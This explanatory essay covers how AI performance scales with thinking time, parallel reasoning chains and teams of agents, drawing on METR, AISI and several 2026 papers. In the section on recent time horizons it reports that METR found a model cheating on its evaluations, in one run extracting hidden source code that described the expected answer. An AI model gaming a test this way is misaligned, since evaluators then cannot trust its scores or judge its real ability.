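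Newer models generally gained more from large budgets. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models, Opus 4 and GPT-5, levelled off early, while most of the later ones were still improving at higher budgets. At the level of individual tasks, McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models solved harder tasks and solved them more consistently. Reductions in token use were less consistent, and they found no significant reduction on FrontierMath. AISI adds that newer models do worse than the ones they replaced on 10–30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark.

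The curves overstate the models' performance because they count an attempt as a success if any of its submissions was right, even if the model later replaced it with a wrong one. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25 points when the model learned whether it was right and 9 when it didn't. A researcher with an open question and no verifier wouldn't get that feedback, and would also have to work out which answer to believe.

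### What a logarithmic axis hides

A straight line on a chart like o1's has the equation

score = a + b × log₁₀(C)

where C is the compute and b is the number of points gained for each tenfold increase. To gain d more points, you have to multiply C by 10^(d/b), however much you are already spending. FrontierMath's average gain of 11.7 points came from going from 1 million tokens to 10 million. If the line stayed straight, the next 11.7 points would need 100 million and the 11.7 after that a billion. The first step costs 9 million extra tokens and the third costs 900 million.

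When a model thinks in a single chain, each further gain of the same size takes ten times as long. If the first result takes an hour, the next gains take ten hours, four days, six weeks and more than a year. A chip that runs the chain ten times as fast allows one more gain in the same time.

The philosopher Toby Ord has criticised charts of this kind because the logarithmic axis makes a steeply rising cost look like steady progress. On a linear axis, the same line rises sharply and then flattens. In his view, a model that needs ten times the compute for every equal gain will soon become too expensive for most uses.

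An average score may be the wrong measure when somebody wants one particular result. A company that spends $100,000 to raise an exam score by a few points has wasted its money, but the same amount may be a bargain if it settles an open problem that $100 could not. Some tasks do require a minimum amount of thinking. About 8% of the tasks in AISI's cybersecurity suite needed at least 10 million tokens before any model solved them. No model used fewer than 30 million to complete AISI's simulated network attack *The Last Ones*, which would take an expert roughly 20 hours. But those tasks all had known solutions. With an open problem, nobody can tell in advance whether the model needs ten times more thinking or ten billion times more, or whether it would ever solve the problem.

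Part of the rising cost also comes from taking on bigger jobs. *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, a post from the AI safety group Redwood Research, separates this from spending more on the same job. If a model uses forty times the tokens on a task that would take a person forty times as long, it is no more expensive relative to the person. The worrying case is when a model's cost rises as a share of what a human would charge for the same work.

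AISI's data look more like the harmless case. Across 289 software and cybersecurity tasks, the fewest tokens with which any agent solved a task grew in proportion to the time a skilled person needs raised to a power of about 0.7 to 1. At a power of 1, a task that takes a person twice as long needs twice the tokens. This may also be why the curves rise so smoothly, since each larger budget lets agents solve another batch of longer tasks. However, AISI's own rounded examples rise far more steeply than a power of 1 allows: thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour and billions for a week.

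### How long a task can a model finish?

The best-known measure of this is the time horizon, described in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. METR pays skilled people to do software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks and records how long they take. It then runs an AI agent on the same tasks and fits a curve of the agent's success rate against human time. The time horizon is the human time at which the curve gives a 50% success rate. A two-hour horizon therefore refers to tasks that take skilled people two hours, though the agent may finish them in minutes.

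Horizons also depend on token budgets. For its cybersecurity tasks, AISI calculated 80% horizons, the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. One recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens per task to about four hours with 50 million. At the current frontier, the same increase lengthened the horizon from roughly two hours to 14. Among models released over the past year, the upward trend in horizons is about 60% steeper at the larger budget, so testing with a small budget also underestimates how fast models are improving.

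Ord has proposed a simple model of why agents fail more on longer tasks. Suppose that for every hour of human work a task contains, the agent has the same chance p of getting through without a fatal mistake. Its chance of getting through t hours is then p^t. If H is the 50% horizon, this becomes

S(t) = 2^(−t/H)

If Ord is right, an agent with a 16-hour horizon would finish an eight-hour task 71% of the time, a 40-hour task 18% of the time and a 160-hour task about once in a thousand attempts. Such an agent would almost always fail at a month-long project that has to go right from start to finish.

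The formula also predicts that the 80% horizon is 0.32 times the 50% horizon. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a 50% horizon of 16 hours, which gives a predicted 80% horizon of about 5.2 hours. The measured value was 3.1 hours. This is a weak test because METR warns that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, but a longer true 50% horizon would widen the gap.

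Figures from inside OpenAI allow another check on whether agents fail at a constant rate. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a report in the Russian technology press, the company's agents now complete 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. If the failure rate were constant, doubling a task's length would square the success rate, so 46% would fall to about 21%. In March, the agents completed 23% of the shorter tasks and 13% of the longer ones, where the formula predicts 5%. Both times, they did much better on the longer tasks than predicted. However, OpenAI's staff choose which tasks to hand over, and may choose the longer ones more carefully.

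METR's results for GPT-5 suggest that the formula goes wrong by treating every attempt as a coin toss at odds set by the task's length. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, so it should succeed between 40% and 63% of the time on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours. METR ran each task six times, and GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of these tasks and failed every time on another third. If every attempt were a coin toss at the predicted odds, fewer than 7% of the tasks would show six successes and fewer than 5% would show six failures.

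An agent finds some tasks easy and others impossible, but its average success rate doesn't show this. Suppose it has a 90% chance on half of the tasks and a 10% chance on the rest, for an average of 50%. If the tasks are twice as long, the chances fall to 81% and 1%. The average is then 41%, while Ord's formula gives 25%. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found another departure from the formula in data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for the systems than two-minute tasks, although the formula implies 15 times the risk.

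This is better for long research than a constant failure rate would be, because an agent that fails most month-long projects may still be able to complete some of them. It also means that running the same agent again won't help much with a project it can't do.

### What the newest horizons are worth

METR estimated a time horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, but the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). Opus 4.6 had solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so METR had little evidence for setting an upper bound on its ability. In June, METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested on its standard setup, so the model's estimated horizon depended heavily on how METR scored the runs with cheating. In one such run, the model extracted hidden source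 code that described the expected answer.

METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., November 2026), uses harder tasks. Its main results are that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months (Faisal, 2026, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, citing The Information).

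The growth rate is probably more reliable than the week. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an independent analysis, reworked METR's earlier figures to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But a systematic error in the human times as large as the normal spread between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

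A week also seems long compared with OpenAI's internal figures, in which agents fail at about half of all research tasks of two to four hours. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data from OpenAI and Google to argue that METR's chart badly overstates what AI can do in real research, and that the gap is widening. METR's tasks are self-contained and a program can score them, while real work depends on context that nobody has written down. METR also times people who are new to the task, and says that an experienced colleague would often be quicker. Both sets of figures can therefore be right, but the shorter time is the better starting point for planning a real project.

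### When longer thinking stops helping

Many failed attempts end before using their whole token budget. McFadyen and colleagues stopped an attempt once the model had given essentially the same answer three times in a row. About six in seven failed FrontierMath attempts ended this way, even though the model received automated feedback each time that its answer was wrong. The model had stopped producing new answers, so a larger budget would have produced more repetition. On TerminalBench, where an agent can run a command and see what happens, nearly four in ten failed attempts used the whole budget, so some of them might have succeeded with a larger one.

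AISI suspects that results differ between benchmarks mostly because agents can check their work on some tasks but not others. An agent can run its code or try an attack, see whether it worked, and fix its mistakes, but it can't test an answer to a clinical question this way. The HealthBench curve may also be flat because the models lacked the medical knowledge or because the automatic grader could not recognise better answers.

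More thinking sometimes makes answers worse, a problem known as overthinking. On HealthBench, models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. On Humanity's Last Exam, accuracy reportedly peaks when a model can spend up to 16,000 tokens reasoning before it replies, so McFadyen and colleagues capped each reply at that length. But when the model could submit an answer and start again, total scores on the same exam kept rising as token use grew into the millions. A likely cause of overthinking is that everything in a chain of thought becomes input for what follows, so later steps build on an early mistake and a summary may record it as fact.

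Research involves many decisions that an agent can't check as it goes. In its November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its researchers judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Neither test measured the effect of thinking time, but AISI would expect extra tokens to help least on tasks like these.

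### Do long chains mean slower progress?

If new abilities first appear only in very long chains of thought, AI progress might be slower than people feared. The first model able to do a month of research might need weeks and a great deal of computing to do it, and each further gain of the same size would require multiplying the computing again. The long waits Brown described for testing would also slow training, since reinforcement learning needs many attempts. Readers debated this in *cot scaling implies slower takeoff speeds*, a forum thread from when o1 was new.

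One reader replied that a model can use far more tokens than a person and still finish sooner. A model that writes 100 tokens per second around the clock produces about 300 times as many tokens as a person who thinks at one token per second for eight hours a day, so it would be slower only if it needed more than 300 times as many. The person takes about a month to think a million tokens, and the model takes under three hours. The same reader doubted that many problems can be solved only with that much extra thinking: if one person can solve a problem in a month and a less able person has failed at it for 20 years, another 20 years will probably not help.

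Another reader objected that on a logarithmic scale the fair comparison is between 100 months and 10,000, and nobody has watched a person work on a problem for 10,000 months. The model's 300-fold speed advantage also covers only about two and a half tenfold steps, so a model weak enough to need three more tenfold steps of work than a person will still be slower.

METR's measurements fall between these positions. Agents are typically several times faster than people, though only on tasks the agents can already complete. This is partly because they write code in one go and have less to look up. The speedup is still far below a hundredfold, so extra tokens and waiting for tools must use up most of the difference in raw speed.

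Other readers objected to the word "slower". In this debate, a slow takeoff means that AI takes months or years to go from below human ability to far above it, and it can still begin earlier than a fast one. Longer thinking lets a laboratory get the ability of a future model from a current one at a high price, which makes progress smoother and may bring it forward. A laboratory might also use an expensive long chain of thought to discover a much more efficient kind of model, and then the old cost curve would no longer apply.

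Progress has sped up since that exchange. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's finding that benchmark scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Outsiders can't fully check this because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. If the finding holds, the pace of progress nearly doubled despite any delay from longer chains.

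## What do parallel chains of thought buy on a single question?

A single chain of thought often stops improving long before the budget is spent. The operator can then run more chains on the same question and combine their results into one answer. If there is a way to tell right answers from wrong ones, this can turn a 2% chance of success into a very good one. Parallel chains seldom produce the answer sooner, though. The methods that do have so far solved maths problems about 1.1 to 1.7 times as fast.

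### The success formula

The simplest method is independent sampling. The operator gives N chains the same question, and because the model picks each token partly at random, the chains take different routes. If one attempt succeeds with probability q, it fails with probability 1 − q, and all N fail with probability (1 − q)^N. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

1 − (1 − q)^N

With q = 2% and N = 100, all the attempts fail about 13% of the time, so at least one succeeds about 87% of the time. At the same q, it takes 35 attempts to reach a 50% chance of at least one success and 228 to reach 99%.

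The formula assumes that attempts are independent and that q is the same for every question, which METR's repeated runs of GPT-5 already put in doubt. If q is 4% for half the questions and zero for the rest, the average is still 2%, but 100 attempts at each question will solve only about 49% of them.

In *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026) at ByteDance tested repeated attempts on 456 hard programming competition problems. Their model solved about 38% of the problems with one attempt each. If every attempt had a 38% chance of success, ten attempts per problem would solve 99% of them, but even 256 attempts solved only 73%. Before the model had practised writing solutions through reinforcement learning, 256 attempts solved less than 60%. Training therefore let the model solve problems that the earlier version had missed in 256 attempts.

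### Picking the right attempt

The formula gives the chance that at least one answer is right. With q = 2%, a set of 100 answers contains about two right ones, so picking one at random is right 2% of the time, the same as a single attempt. Reaching the full 87% requires a perfect verifier. The usual method, best-of-N, has a verifier score every answer and keeps the one with the highest score.

A verifier's errors matter most on hard questions. Suppose it accepts every right answer and one in ten wrong answers. From 100 attempts at q = 2%, it accepts two right answers and about ten wrong ones, so only one in six accepted answers is right. At q = 50%, 91% of the answers it accepts are right.

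The ByteDance team had no tests to run at answer time, so it trained the model to judge its own programs. After training, about 89% of the solutions it accepted were right, up from 78%. With eight attempts per problem, choosing by one verdict on each attempt scored 43%, and choosing by eight verdicts scored 48%. A perfect selector would have scored 54%. More verdicts did not close the gap, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that the main limit is the model's skill at judging solutions. A program that checks formal proofs can remove this limit in mathematics, but most research has nothing as reliable.

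Without a verifier, the operator can use majority voting, which picks the most common final answer. Voting works when the correct chains agree and the incorrect ones make different mistakes. If 30% of chains reach the right answer and no single wrong answer gets more than 10%, a vote over 100 chains will almost always be right. But if 40% of chains reach the same wrong answer, a vote over 1,000 chains will almost certainly be wrong, even though a single chain had a 30% chance of being right. Voting also needs short answers that can be compared automatically, because two correct computer programs, proofs or research plans rarely have the same text.

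A model can also read all the attempts and work out a final answer from them. *HeavySkill* (2026) tested this on 10,000 questions with 16 attempts each. When more than half the attempts were right, the final answer was right over 98% of the time. When fewer than half were right, the model could often still find the right answer. Overall, this method consistently beat voting. Unlike voting, it lets the model look for errors in the reasoning behind each answer. But the model can't start reading until the attempts are finished, which adds to the wait.

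### Why the answer does not come sooner

If one chain takes an hour, a hundred chains that start together also take about an hour, because each works through the whole problem. Voting takes slightly longer, since the slowest chain must finish first. Batching also slows each chain somewhat. *On the Overscaling Curse of Parallel Thinking* (Wang, Zhang and Wang, 2026) found that 128 chains took only two to three times as long as one, and the difference shrank as chains got longer.

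Parallel sampling saves time when success depends on luck and the alternative is to keep retrying. If each one-hour chain has a q = 2% chance of success, somebody who runs chains one after another and checks each result needs 50 attempts on average, or about two days. Running a hundred chains at once gives an 87% chance of finding the answer in little more than an hour. Sampling doesn't help when every successful attempt has to be long.

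### How ThreadWeaver splits a chain

To shorten the attempt itself, the model has to divide its chain of thought into parts that can run at the same time. Lian, Wang and colleagues (2026) at Meta and the University of California, Berkeley, trained a model to do this in *ThreadWeaver*.

The model starts with an ordinary chain. When it reaches work it can divide, it writes a marker that opens a parallel block, then a numbered outline of the separate tasks. A controlling program stops the model at the end of the outline and sends one request per task to the chips. Each request contains all the text so far and the number of its task, and starts a separate thread. The threads run at the same time, without access to each other's text. When all have finished, the program joins their text in order, and the model continues from there as a single chain. It can open more blocks later, but not from within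 a thread.

In one example, the model evaluates sin(arcsin 0.4 + arcsin 0.5) · sin(arcsin 0.5 − arcsin 0.4). One thread looks for an algebraic identity while another computes the value numerically and gets about 0.09. After the threads rejoin, the model opens a second block, in which one thread uses the identity to derive exactly 0.09 and the other repeats the numerical check.

Lian and colleagues started from Qwen3-8B, an open reasoning model with 8 billion weights. They had GPT-5 mark the independent parts of 1,000 of its correct chains for maths problems, with light edits so that no thread referred to another. Filtering left 959 training examples. The trained model then attempted 53,000 problems in the new format, and the team trained it further on the 17,491 attempts that were correct and well formed. This second round helped because GPT-5 had chosen its splits after seeing the finished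 solution, whereas the model has to choose them before it knows how the solution will go.

The last stage was reinforcement learning. A right answer earned 1 point plus a speed bonus of η/2, up to a maximum of 0.2, where

η = 1 − L_longest / L_total

L_total is the number of tokens in the whole solution, and L_longest is the number on the longest path through it, which Lian and colleagues call token latency. Suppose a chain writes 4,000 tokens, splits into threads of 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000, and then writes 1,000 more. The total is 11,000 tokens, but the longest path is 8,000 (4,000 + 3,000 + 1,000). That gives η = 0.27 and a bonus of 0.14.

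Wrong answers earned no bonus, but training could still favour speed over correctness. Many training recipes divide rewards by their spread across the attempts at a problem. When every attempt was right, only the bonuses differed, and the division magnified these small differences. The model scored 74.8% on AIME24, the 2024 edition of the school maths exam, with this step and 79.9% without it.

The table compares ThreadWeaver with the same base model after the same amount of reinforcement learning on single chains.

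| Benchmark | Accuracy, single chain | Accuracy, ThreadWeaver | Tokens on longest path, single chain | Tokens on longest path, ThreadWeaver | Average speed-up per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME24 | 78.3% | 79.9% | 19,400 | 16,900 | 1.14 |
| AIME25 | 61.6% | 60.5% | 24,600 | 24,000 | 1.03 |
| AMC23 | 92.6% | 92.3% | 13,800 | 12,000 | 1.16 |
| MATH500 | 91.8% | 91.4% | 7,200 | 6,400 | 1.23 |
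| Minerva Math | 43.9% | 43.7% | 10,600 | 7,300 | 1.53 |
| OlympiadBench | 65.0% | 63.5% | 15,200 | 12,800 | 1.21 |
| Average | 72.2% | 71.9% | 15,100 | 13,200 | 1.22 |

Accuracy hardly changed, and the average speed-up was 1.22. The ratio of average path lengths, which gives long problems more weight, is only 1.14. One Minerva problem ran 3.56 times as fast, while some others ran slightly slower. Minerva gained most because many of its problems contain separate calculations. AIME25 had the longest chains and gained least, which suggests that long research may not speed up much.

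Splitting also adds tokens, because the model has to write outlines and threads without access to each other's output repeat work. On AIME25, the threaded solutions totaled 27,300 tokens, compared with 24,600 for the single chains. ThreadWeaver looks 1.18 times as fast on that exam when measured against its own token total, but the user gets the answer only 1.03 times as fast as with a single chain.

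Amdahl's law explains part of the modest result. In the 17,491 training examples, about 68% of the tokens were in parallel blocks, with about 2.5 threads per block. If the threads were equally long, the law would give a speed-up of 1.7 over running them one after another. The examples averaged 1.22, probably in large part because each block takes as long as its longest thread.

Lian and colleagues also timed 50 problems from MATH500. A single GPU took 162 seconds per problem on average, and four GPUs running the threads took 142, about an eighth less.

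### Trying several routes at once

ThreadWeaver mainly divides a problem into subtasks, the parts that the answer needs. But in much of a long chain, the model tries an idea, sees it fail and tries another. *Parason* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls these attempts trials. It examines the reasoning of nine models on 100 problems from Humanity's Last Exam. Trials made up between 50.6% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) and 76.1% (GPT-5.5) of the steps that could run in parallel. The share was lower for every model on a second set of maths problems. Commercial developers hide their models' full reasoning, so for those models the paper counts steps in summaries.

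In one example from Zhang and colleagues, the task is to make 24 from the numbers 6, 9, 9 and 10. An ordinary chain tries one combination after another until it reaches 9 × 10 ÷ 6 + 9. The trained model, also called Parason, tries several combinations in separate branches, then continues with the text of all of them, including the dead ends. They report an average speed-up of about 1.7 times on maths benchmarks, with competitive accuracy.

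The high share of trials is encouraging for research, where nobody knows in advance which approach will work. But running trials together uses extra computation, since a single chain that succeeds on its second idea never has to try the other eight. The model also can't learn from one failure before choosing the next idea. Teams of agents split whole projects similarly, but into much larger pieces.

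### How many chains are wasted?

In their overscaling study, Wang and colleagues examined how many of the chains in a large sample are useful. They tested four models with 4 to 8 billion weights on seven benchmarks, using up to 128 chains per question and three ways of selecting the answer: voting, a trained scoring model and a perfect verifier. For each of the 84 combinations of model, benchmark and selection method, they found the number of chains that gave the best score on the whole benchmark, and then the smallest number that gave the best result on each question.

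In 78 of the 84 combinations, the average question needed less than half of the chains it received. With Qwen3-4B and voting on MATH500, it needed only 6%. A minority of questions improve steadily as more chains vote, which raises the best number of chains for the whole benchmark. Most of the others need few chains. The model gets some of them right every time and others wrong every time. On some questions, accuracy falls towards zero as more chains vote, because the most common answer is wrong.

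The measure somewhat overstates the waste for a researcher. A question that the model never answers correctly counts as needing only one chain, because more chains don't improve the result, but a researcher can't identify such questions in advance.

Some methods try to save computation by starting a few chains, checking how well they agree and adding more if necessary. Wang and colleagues tested four of these methods with Qwen3-4B on the seven benchmarks. In 27 of 28 cases, the methods took longer than running all the chains at once, up to five times as long, because each batch had to wait for the one before. The team's alternative is a small predictor that sets the number of chains before they start, based on the model's internal state after reading the question. It took 40–79% of the usual time at about the same accuracy. When time is short, it is therefore better to set the number of chains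 at the start, even if some turn out to be unnecessary.

### Chains that share what they find

Independent chains also waste effort by rediscovering each other's results. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Share More, Search Less*, describe this with a simplified statistical model. If the errors of any two chains have correlation ρ, then N chains carry as much information as

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

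independent ones. With ρ = 0.1, 64 chains are worth about nine, and no number of chains is worth more than ten.

To fix this, they let chains exchange notes as they run. The chains pause every 2,048 tokens, and the model extracts short notes from each, such as intermediate results, constraints or counterexamples. A program removes near-duplicates and gives up to 512 of the remaining notes to every chain. The method needs no extra training. The team tested it on two Qwen3 models, with 4 and 30 billion weights, using 8 to 128 chains on problems from AIME and HMMT, another student competition. Chains that shared notes were more accurate than independent ones in the same wall-clock time.

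Sharing too early makes the chains reason in similar ways. In the tests with 64 chains of the smaller model, average accuracy per chain on the 2024 HMMT problems was 53.1% when the chains shared from the start. It was 58.4% when they worked alone until the rate of new notes had fallen to 40% of its initial level. On the 2025 problems, accuracy was 63.4% with early sharing and 66.8% with delayed sharing.

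Sharing notes also takes time. On the 2024 problems, extracting and filtering them added 84 seconds to 368 seconds of thinking. The chips may also have to reprocess each chain's text whenever the notes change. So although sharing reduces the number of tokens the chains write, it looks less attractive when computation matters more than time.

### Longer or parallel thinking at equal compute

Comparisons at equal compute disagree, largely because they define longer thinking differently. In the ByteDance study by Zhang and colleagues, a single thread wrote a program, judged it and revised it in response to the criticism, for up to 16 rounds. With 160,000 tokens, this scored about 49%, while separate attempts without revision scored 45%. Revision did better at every token budget, since each new version could fix a specific mistake in the last one. *The Sequential Edge* (2025) compared chains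 that build on each other with independent ones, using five models and three benchmarks. The dependent chains also did better, in 43 of 45 set-ups.

Parallel chains did better in other experiments. *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) gave each question 16,000 tokens and found parallel chains about 22% more accurate than a single chain that the researchers kept telling to think more. That is a weak form of longer thinking, since the chain gets no new information about what might be wrong. In *ParaThinker* (2025), two chains of 16,000 tokens did better on AIME problems than one of 32,000. The single chain gained nothing beyond 32,000 tokens. However, the models had only 1.5 and 7 billion weights, and a model trained to use longer chains might have kept improving.

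*Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) gives a theoretical model of the trade-off between running parallel attempts and thinking longer in one. In its example, an attempt with one unit of thinking fails 16% of the time, and unlimited thinking lowers that only to 8%. If three one-unit attempts are independent, a majority vote over them fails 7% of the time, while one attempt with three units fails 9%. But attempts by the same model tend to share mistakes. Voting still does better at a correlation of 0.2, but longer thinking does better at 0.5, because about half of the 16% then consists of failures that all the attempts share, which voting can't remove. Parallel chains therefore help most when thinking longer no longer improves results much and the remaining mistakes differ from chain to chain.

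The better approach also depends on the question. One long chain works better when the model must carry out many steps and keep track of the result. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) tested such a task with Google's Gemma 3 models and found that voting over many quick answers was far less accurate than a chain of thought that used the same number of tokens. Parallel attempts work better when a question has many possible routes to an answer that is easy to check, because only one attempt has to succeed.

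Short programming problems fall in between. *Fewer Bits, More Tries* (2026) compared eight attempts without a chain of thought with one attempt that used one, and used public tests to select programs. On one benchmark, the eight attempts scored within 0.2 points of the single attempt in less than half the time. On another, the single attempt scored 1.3 points higher and was 1.64 times as fast. On a third, the eight attempts scored 1.3 points higher in similar time.

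### Longer or parallel thinking at equal time

When time is the limit instead of compute, parallel chains look much better, because they can use chips that a single chain would leave idle. In the ByteDance study, a single thread of repeated revision levelled off at about 55% after 500,000 tokens. Sixteen such threads, with the best solution chosen at the end, reached 61% with 7.6 million tokens. That is about 475,000 tokens per thread, so with enough chips the sixteen threads would gain six points in about the same time as the single thread, using roughly 15 times the computation. The extra threads would not have helped with a problem whose steps all depend on each other.

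## How much sooner does a team of agents finish a long task?

A team of agents divides up a long task, whereas sixteen threads working on the same question each go through the whole problem. On software and other tasks that divide well, experiments suggest that ten times as many agents finish roughly two and a half to five times as fast. On tasks that don't divide, or with models not trained to cooperate, a team often does worse than a single agent.

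### Who decides what each agent does

In most systems a lead agent breaks up the task, gives the pieces to workers and puts the results together. Lin's *Agent swarms and the new model economics* describes a layered version used by Cursor, which makes programming tools. Planner agents keep splitting a goal until each part is small enough for one worker. Planners never write code and workers never plan, so neither fills its context with text it doesn't need. A single agent on a long job has to keep track of both the overall plan and the current detail, and tends to lose sight of one. Lin suspects that avoiding this problem helps more than working in parallel does.

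The split also saves money, because only the planners need an expensive model. Cursor had teams of agents rebuild SQLite, a database program, from its 835-page manual. A run with Claude Opus 4.8 as planner and a cheaper model as workers cost $1,339, while a run with GPT-5.5 in both roles cost $10,565. Both eventually passed the whole test suite.

A lead agent can become a bottleneck because it reads every report in a single chain of thought. If each worker reports once an hour and the lead needs a minute to deal with each report, it can manage at most 60 workers. Extra layers of planners raise that limit, but each layer adds a delay and another summary that can leave out information.

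The other main design has no lead. In *Agensh* (Zhan, Song and colleagues, 2026), a system from Microsoft Research, every worker receives the same instructions apart from its own ID and repeats the same five steps. In the tests, the workers had to rebuild an existing program that they could run but not read.

A worker first reads the goal, the current code and the team's recent findings, and runs the original program to look for behaviour that nobody has reproduced yet. It then claims a sub-task by posting a short notice on a shared board. If two claims overlap, the workers settle it by direct message. The worker writes the code in its own copy of the project, then runs the original program and the new version on the same inputs and compares the results. Finally, it merges its code into the team's main version. If the merge fails because another worker has changed the same lines, it brings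 in the latest version, fixes the conflict and tries again. After merging, it posts a summary of what changed and returns to the first step.

Workers don't wait for each other to finish a round. The board also holds confirmed facts and failed ideas. In the instructions, failed ideas rank as the most valuable entries because recording them keeps other workers from trying them again.

### What 1,024 agents did in six hours

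Zhan and colleagues tested Agensh on the five hardest of the 200 tasks in ProgramBench, a benchmark in which agents rebuild software without internet access. The five programs include FFmpeg, which processes video, and pandoc, which converts documents between formats. The original programs range from about 100,000 to 2.8 million lines of code. Every agent used GPT-5.6 Sol, every team had six hours, and the score was the share of hidden tests that the rebuilt program passed.

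The mean score rose from 19.3% with one agent to 20.7% with eight, 26.5% with 32 and 28.8% with 128. On pandoc, the score rose from 33.9% with one agent to 50.9% with 128 and 55.1% with 1,024. Going from one agent to 128 added 17 points, and going from 128 to 1,024 added about four.

Larger teams worked out procedures that nobody had given them. With 128 agents, workers picked reviewers for their experience in an area and went back to the same ones later. Two workers on pandoc agreed on a routine for handing over finished code, and others adopted it. With 1,024 agents, several workers specialised in merging. A worker with finished code contacted a few of them, chose the first to reply and cancelled the other requests.

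The comparison holds time constant but not computation, since a team of 128 used over a hundred times as much agent time as the single agent. Zhan and colleagues also did not compare the team's result with the best program, as chosen by a test, from 128 agents working separately, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from sharing work.

### The parallelisation exponent

If N agents advance a task N^λ times as fast as one, λ is the parallelisation exponent. At λ = 1 nothing is lost by sharing the work, and at λ = 0 extra agents don't help at all. Two teams of different sizes that reach the same result are enough for an estimate:

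λ = ln(speed-up) / ln(ratio of team sizes)

On pandoc, the team of 128 agents had passed a score of 30% by the 30-minute checkpoint. The team of 32 first did so at the 60-minute checkpoint and the team of eight at 90 minutes. A team 16 times as large was therefore about three times as fast, which gives λ = ln 3 / ln 16, or about 0.4. This estimate is rough because the checkpoints are far apart, and the team of eight could have passed 30% at any time between 60 and 90 minutes.

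This estimate is probably too low for another reason. To reduce clashes, Zhan and colleagues started only one agent every 30 seconds during the first hour. After 30 minutes, about 60 of the 128 agents were running, and the average over that half-hour was about 30. All eight agents in the smaller team were running within four minutes. Measured by the average number of agents running, the larger team was about four times as big and three times as fast, which puts λ near 0.8. But the first 30% of the job was the easy part, which even the single agent managed within six hours. The later behaviour may be harder to divide among agents.

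Two other experiments allow similar estimates. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) trained a mid-sized model to work as a small company, in which a CEO agent hires up to eight specialists, all copies of the same model. Using the same total number of tokens, the company reached about the same average score as a single agent in a third of the time (calculated, not measured). If all the agents write at the same speed, only about three of the nine were writing at once on average, so much of the shortfall from a ninefold speedup came from waiting. *Local Work, Global Progress* (Ilin and Richtárik, 2026) had agents plan routes for robots on a shared floor, and a team of six typically finished the search twice as fast as one agent.

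| Experiment | Ratio of team sizes | Speed-up | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhan and colleagues, pandoc, by nominal team size | 16 | 3 | 0.4 |
| Zhan and colleagues, pandoc, by average number running | about 4 | 3 | 0.8 |
| Zarov and colleagues, average of 12 benchmarks | up to 9 | 3 | 0.5 |
| Ilin and Richtárik, larger routing task | 6 | 2 | 0.4 |

Toby Ord puts λ at 0.5 to 0.7 for teams of GPT-5.6 Sol agents, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. He notes that this is close to what economists have estimated for teams of people. (They call λ the "stepping on toes" parameter.)

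Ord's range implies that 10,000 agents, about as many as OpenAI used for its Navier–Stokes proof, would work between 100 and 630 times as fast as one. A single agent would need somewhere between 100 days and 21 months to do what the team does in a day. The team would also use 16 to 100 times as much total agent time.

This is a long way to extrapolate, because N^λ keeps growing with N while real speed-ups level off. The four-part proof described at the start took one mathematician 14 days and two mathematicians ten, which gives λ = 0.49. With that exponent, a thousand mathematicians should need half a day, but the critical path would still take them ten days. A value of λ therefore describes one task over the range of team sizes that somebody has tried.

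### Duplicated work and merge conflicts

Copies of one model tend to have the same ideas, so they duplicate each other's work more than people would. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test in which 30 agents began building a game at the same moment. Eighteen created branches (separate lines of work on the code) with the same name. In another test, Anthropic told each agent to make something impressive. Over half chose a ray tracer, which draws realistic images, or a compiler that can compile itself, although they could have asked what the others were doing.

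A lead agent doesn't necessarily prevent duplicated work. In an early version of Cursor's system, planners that were unaware of each other built the same component in different ways. One attempt to build SQLite grew to 54 packages, including three separate versions of the SQL component. A redesigned team ended up with nine packages.

Agents that edit the same files also get in each other's way. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* points out that several early products avoided this problem. In Grok 4 Heavy and o3-pro, every copy of the model works on the same question, while the agents in Claude Research take separate subtasks and don't change anything the others depend on. Agents that write one large program together can't avoid changing code the others depend on.

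Cursor's old system produced 68,000 commits, or saved changes, in its first two hours on SQLite with the Grok 4.5 model. It also produced over 70,000 merge conflicts before the company paused it. One file, which 1,173 agents had worked on, accounted for 7,771 of them. According to Lin, workers who met a conflict usually overwrote the other agent's change or gave up their own.

Cursor then added a neutral agent to resolve conflicts, broke up files that had grown too large, and had planners record their decisions in shared documents. With the same model and time limit, the new team had fewer than 1,000 conflicts in four hours and passed 80% of the tests. Cursor reported these figures about its own product, but the difference is too large to be due to chance.

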